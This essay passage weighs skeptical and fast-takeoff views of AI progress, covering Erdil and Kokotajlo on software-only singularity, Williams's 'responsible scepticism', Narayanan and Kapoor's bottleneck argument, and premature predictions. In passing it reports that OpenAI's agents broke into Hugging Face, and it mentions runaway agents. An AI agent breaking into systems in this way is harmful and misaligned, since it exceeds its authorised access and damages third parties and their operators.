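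### Why Ege Erdil still expects a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects AI to automate all work around 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of an intelligence explosion within about three years at 10% to 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of "AI 2027", put it above 50%.

Their main disagreement is about what people call a software-only singularity. In this scenario, AI keeps improving its own software very quickly even though the supply of chips and real-world data hardly grows. A simple model shows why they can differ so much. Suppose it takes 12 months to double the quality of AI software, and that each later doubling takes f times as long as the one before. If f is less than 1:

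> time for all the doublings = 12 months / (1 − f)

At f = 0.5, an endless series of doublings would take two years. At f = 0.8 it would take five, and at f = 1 there would be one doubling a year and no explosion. Better AI makes f smaller, while a shortage of easy ideas or of chips for experiments makes it larger. In reality the doublings would stop at some point, so f has to stay well below 1 for many doublings to produce anything dramatic. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence to be confident that it will. METR's finding doesn't settle this, because it covers one year at one company that was also using more and more chips.

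Erdil seems to expect a shorter wait than he once did. Patel titled a 2025 episode with Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, although the title is only a rough guide to the two guests' views and may refer to a different milestone.

Erdil doubts that an explosion is imminent and thinks it is too early to pause AI development, but he doesn't dismiss the danger. He and Kokotajlo agreed that even a 20% chance was enough for civilization to need a plan that makes sense. Their estimates of the probability of an early explosion differ by a factor of perhaps three to five. In the 2023 forecasting study, both groups expected powerful AI, but their final estimates of the probability of catastrophe differed by a factor of about 170.

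### Williams's responsible skepticism

Williams tries to describe a form of doubt, which he calls "responsible AI scepticism", that is consistent with the progress of the past few years. A responsible skeptic doesn't call today's models stochastic parrots, deny abilities they have or predict that deep learning is about to hit a wall. The skeptic also doesn't assume that human minds contain something mysterious that no machine could copy.

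Doubts remain about three claims, which Williams together calls the superintelligence perspective: AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, this will quickly produce machines far better than people at virtually every mental task, and these machines will transform the world very shortly afterwards. He is broadly sympathetic to doubts about all three.

He begins with the general point that extraordinary changes are rare, so anyone predicting the fastest transformation in history needs extraordinary evidence. This is a sound starting point, but rarity alone can't justify a low estimate forever as evidence comes in. Someone who gave the superintelligence perspective a 1% chance, and then saw evidence ten times as likely if that perspective was true as if it was false, should raise the estimate to about 9%. How much the theorems and the METR report should count is a matter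 of judgement.

Williams is skeptical of the superintelligence perspective, but he knows of no decisive argument against it. He therefore thinks skeptics have to allow that it might be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily on collective decisions. He also argues that the best skeptical arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence more uneven and its effects more gradual than proponents expect.

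"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) and Marcus's 2022 essay both questioned whether language models were going in that direction at all. Williams accepts that they are, and argues about how fast they will get there. His doubts can't support the conclusion that nobody needs to act, and he doesn't use them to argue for it.

### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on bottlenecks

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed argument that even very capable AI will change the world slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they used "normal" to mean that AI is like electricity, which transformed society, rather than like a separate species. That September, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote that anyone who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing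 had probably misunderstood their argument. It was about how people adopt technology and didn't require models to stop improving.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, sort people by whether they take seriously AI's power to transform society, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, think superintelligence will remove the bottlenecks. Others want to protect existing jobs and institutions and make AI fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues take both the power and the bottlenecks seriously, and have founded a research organisation to study the implications of that view.

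Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug takes four years in the laboratory and eight years in clinical trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times as fast, the total falls from 12 years to 8.4, a reduction of only 30%. Kapoor and colleagues think most people who point this out stop too early. They want to ask how trials could become faster and still be safe.

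The argument about bottlenecks works well for AI's benefits but less well for its harms. A hospital has to approve a new drug before it can help patients, whereas an attacker doesn't wait for approval. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any institution having to adopt them.

In response, Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on keeping them from people who would misuse them or on making every model behave well. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected defence. Good backups and quick software repairs would help against both criminals and runaway agents. Resilience helps less against a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to recover, which is what people who fear extinction have in mind.

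They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to look for early signs of it. In their first open-ended tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. Planned repeats of these tests with better models could show whether that doubt has become outdated.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk he gave in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan called the framework correct unless and until there is some future discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. Four months later, METR reported that one company's pace had doubled. People still ran the research, so this wasn't such a discontinuity, but it is a reason to check often for one.

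### People who still call AI a word guesser

Some doubters did not change their arguments. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* reports that the stochastic parrot idea has become the default view among many left-wing American writers. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow called AI "just a word guessing program" in December 2025.

This is a roughly fair description of how a language model produces text, but it doesn't limit what the text can be. For example, Claude produced its contributions to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis one token at a time.

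The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein responded to the warnings of November 2026 by writing, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." Common Dreams quoted this along with a second claim, that the real risk is "the technofascists" who control the technology. The second claim doesn't depend on the first, because Prescod-Weinstein would have even more reason to fear powerful people with AI if the AI were superintelligent.

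In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Amber Sinha (2026) argues more carefully that the language misleads people. Sinha says the panic about rogue minds and the hype about utopia both rely on broken metaphors, which misdirect public concern and derail lawmaking. Metaphors can do that. But one of the two events that Sinha says set off the latest panic was the attack on Hugging Face, and investigators can describe what the agents in that attack did without metaphors about minds.

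### Predictions that came too early

People who expected fast progress have also made bad predictions. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists in 2021.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic, and that people had read too much into the prediction. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, agrees with Amodei about much else but calls the prediction "clearly wrong". Hinton and Amodei both had a reasonable idea of what the technology would be able to do but, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, greatly overestimated how quickly other people would rely on it.

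Kokotajlo's record is more mixed. In 2021 he forecast the next five years of AI, and Williams thinks that forecast has proved surprisingly accurate. However, the original forecast behind "AI 2027" was that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months. Naam calculates that this is more than 100 times too high for real research work. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubled every four months, closing that gap would take a little over two years, and Naam thinks real work is improving more slowly than that.

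Lifland says that if METR's estimate is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had given only about a 4% chance to an acceleration like the one that occurred. The scenario seems to have overestimated how long AI would work alone and underestimated how much it could speed up research while people still supervised it. A skeptic who watches only for machines that can do a researcher's whole job could therefore miss much of the acceleration.
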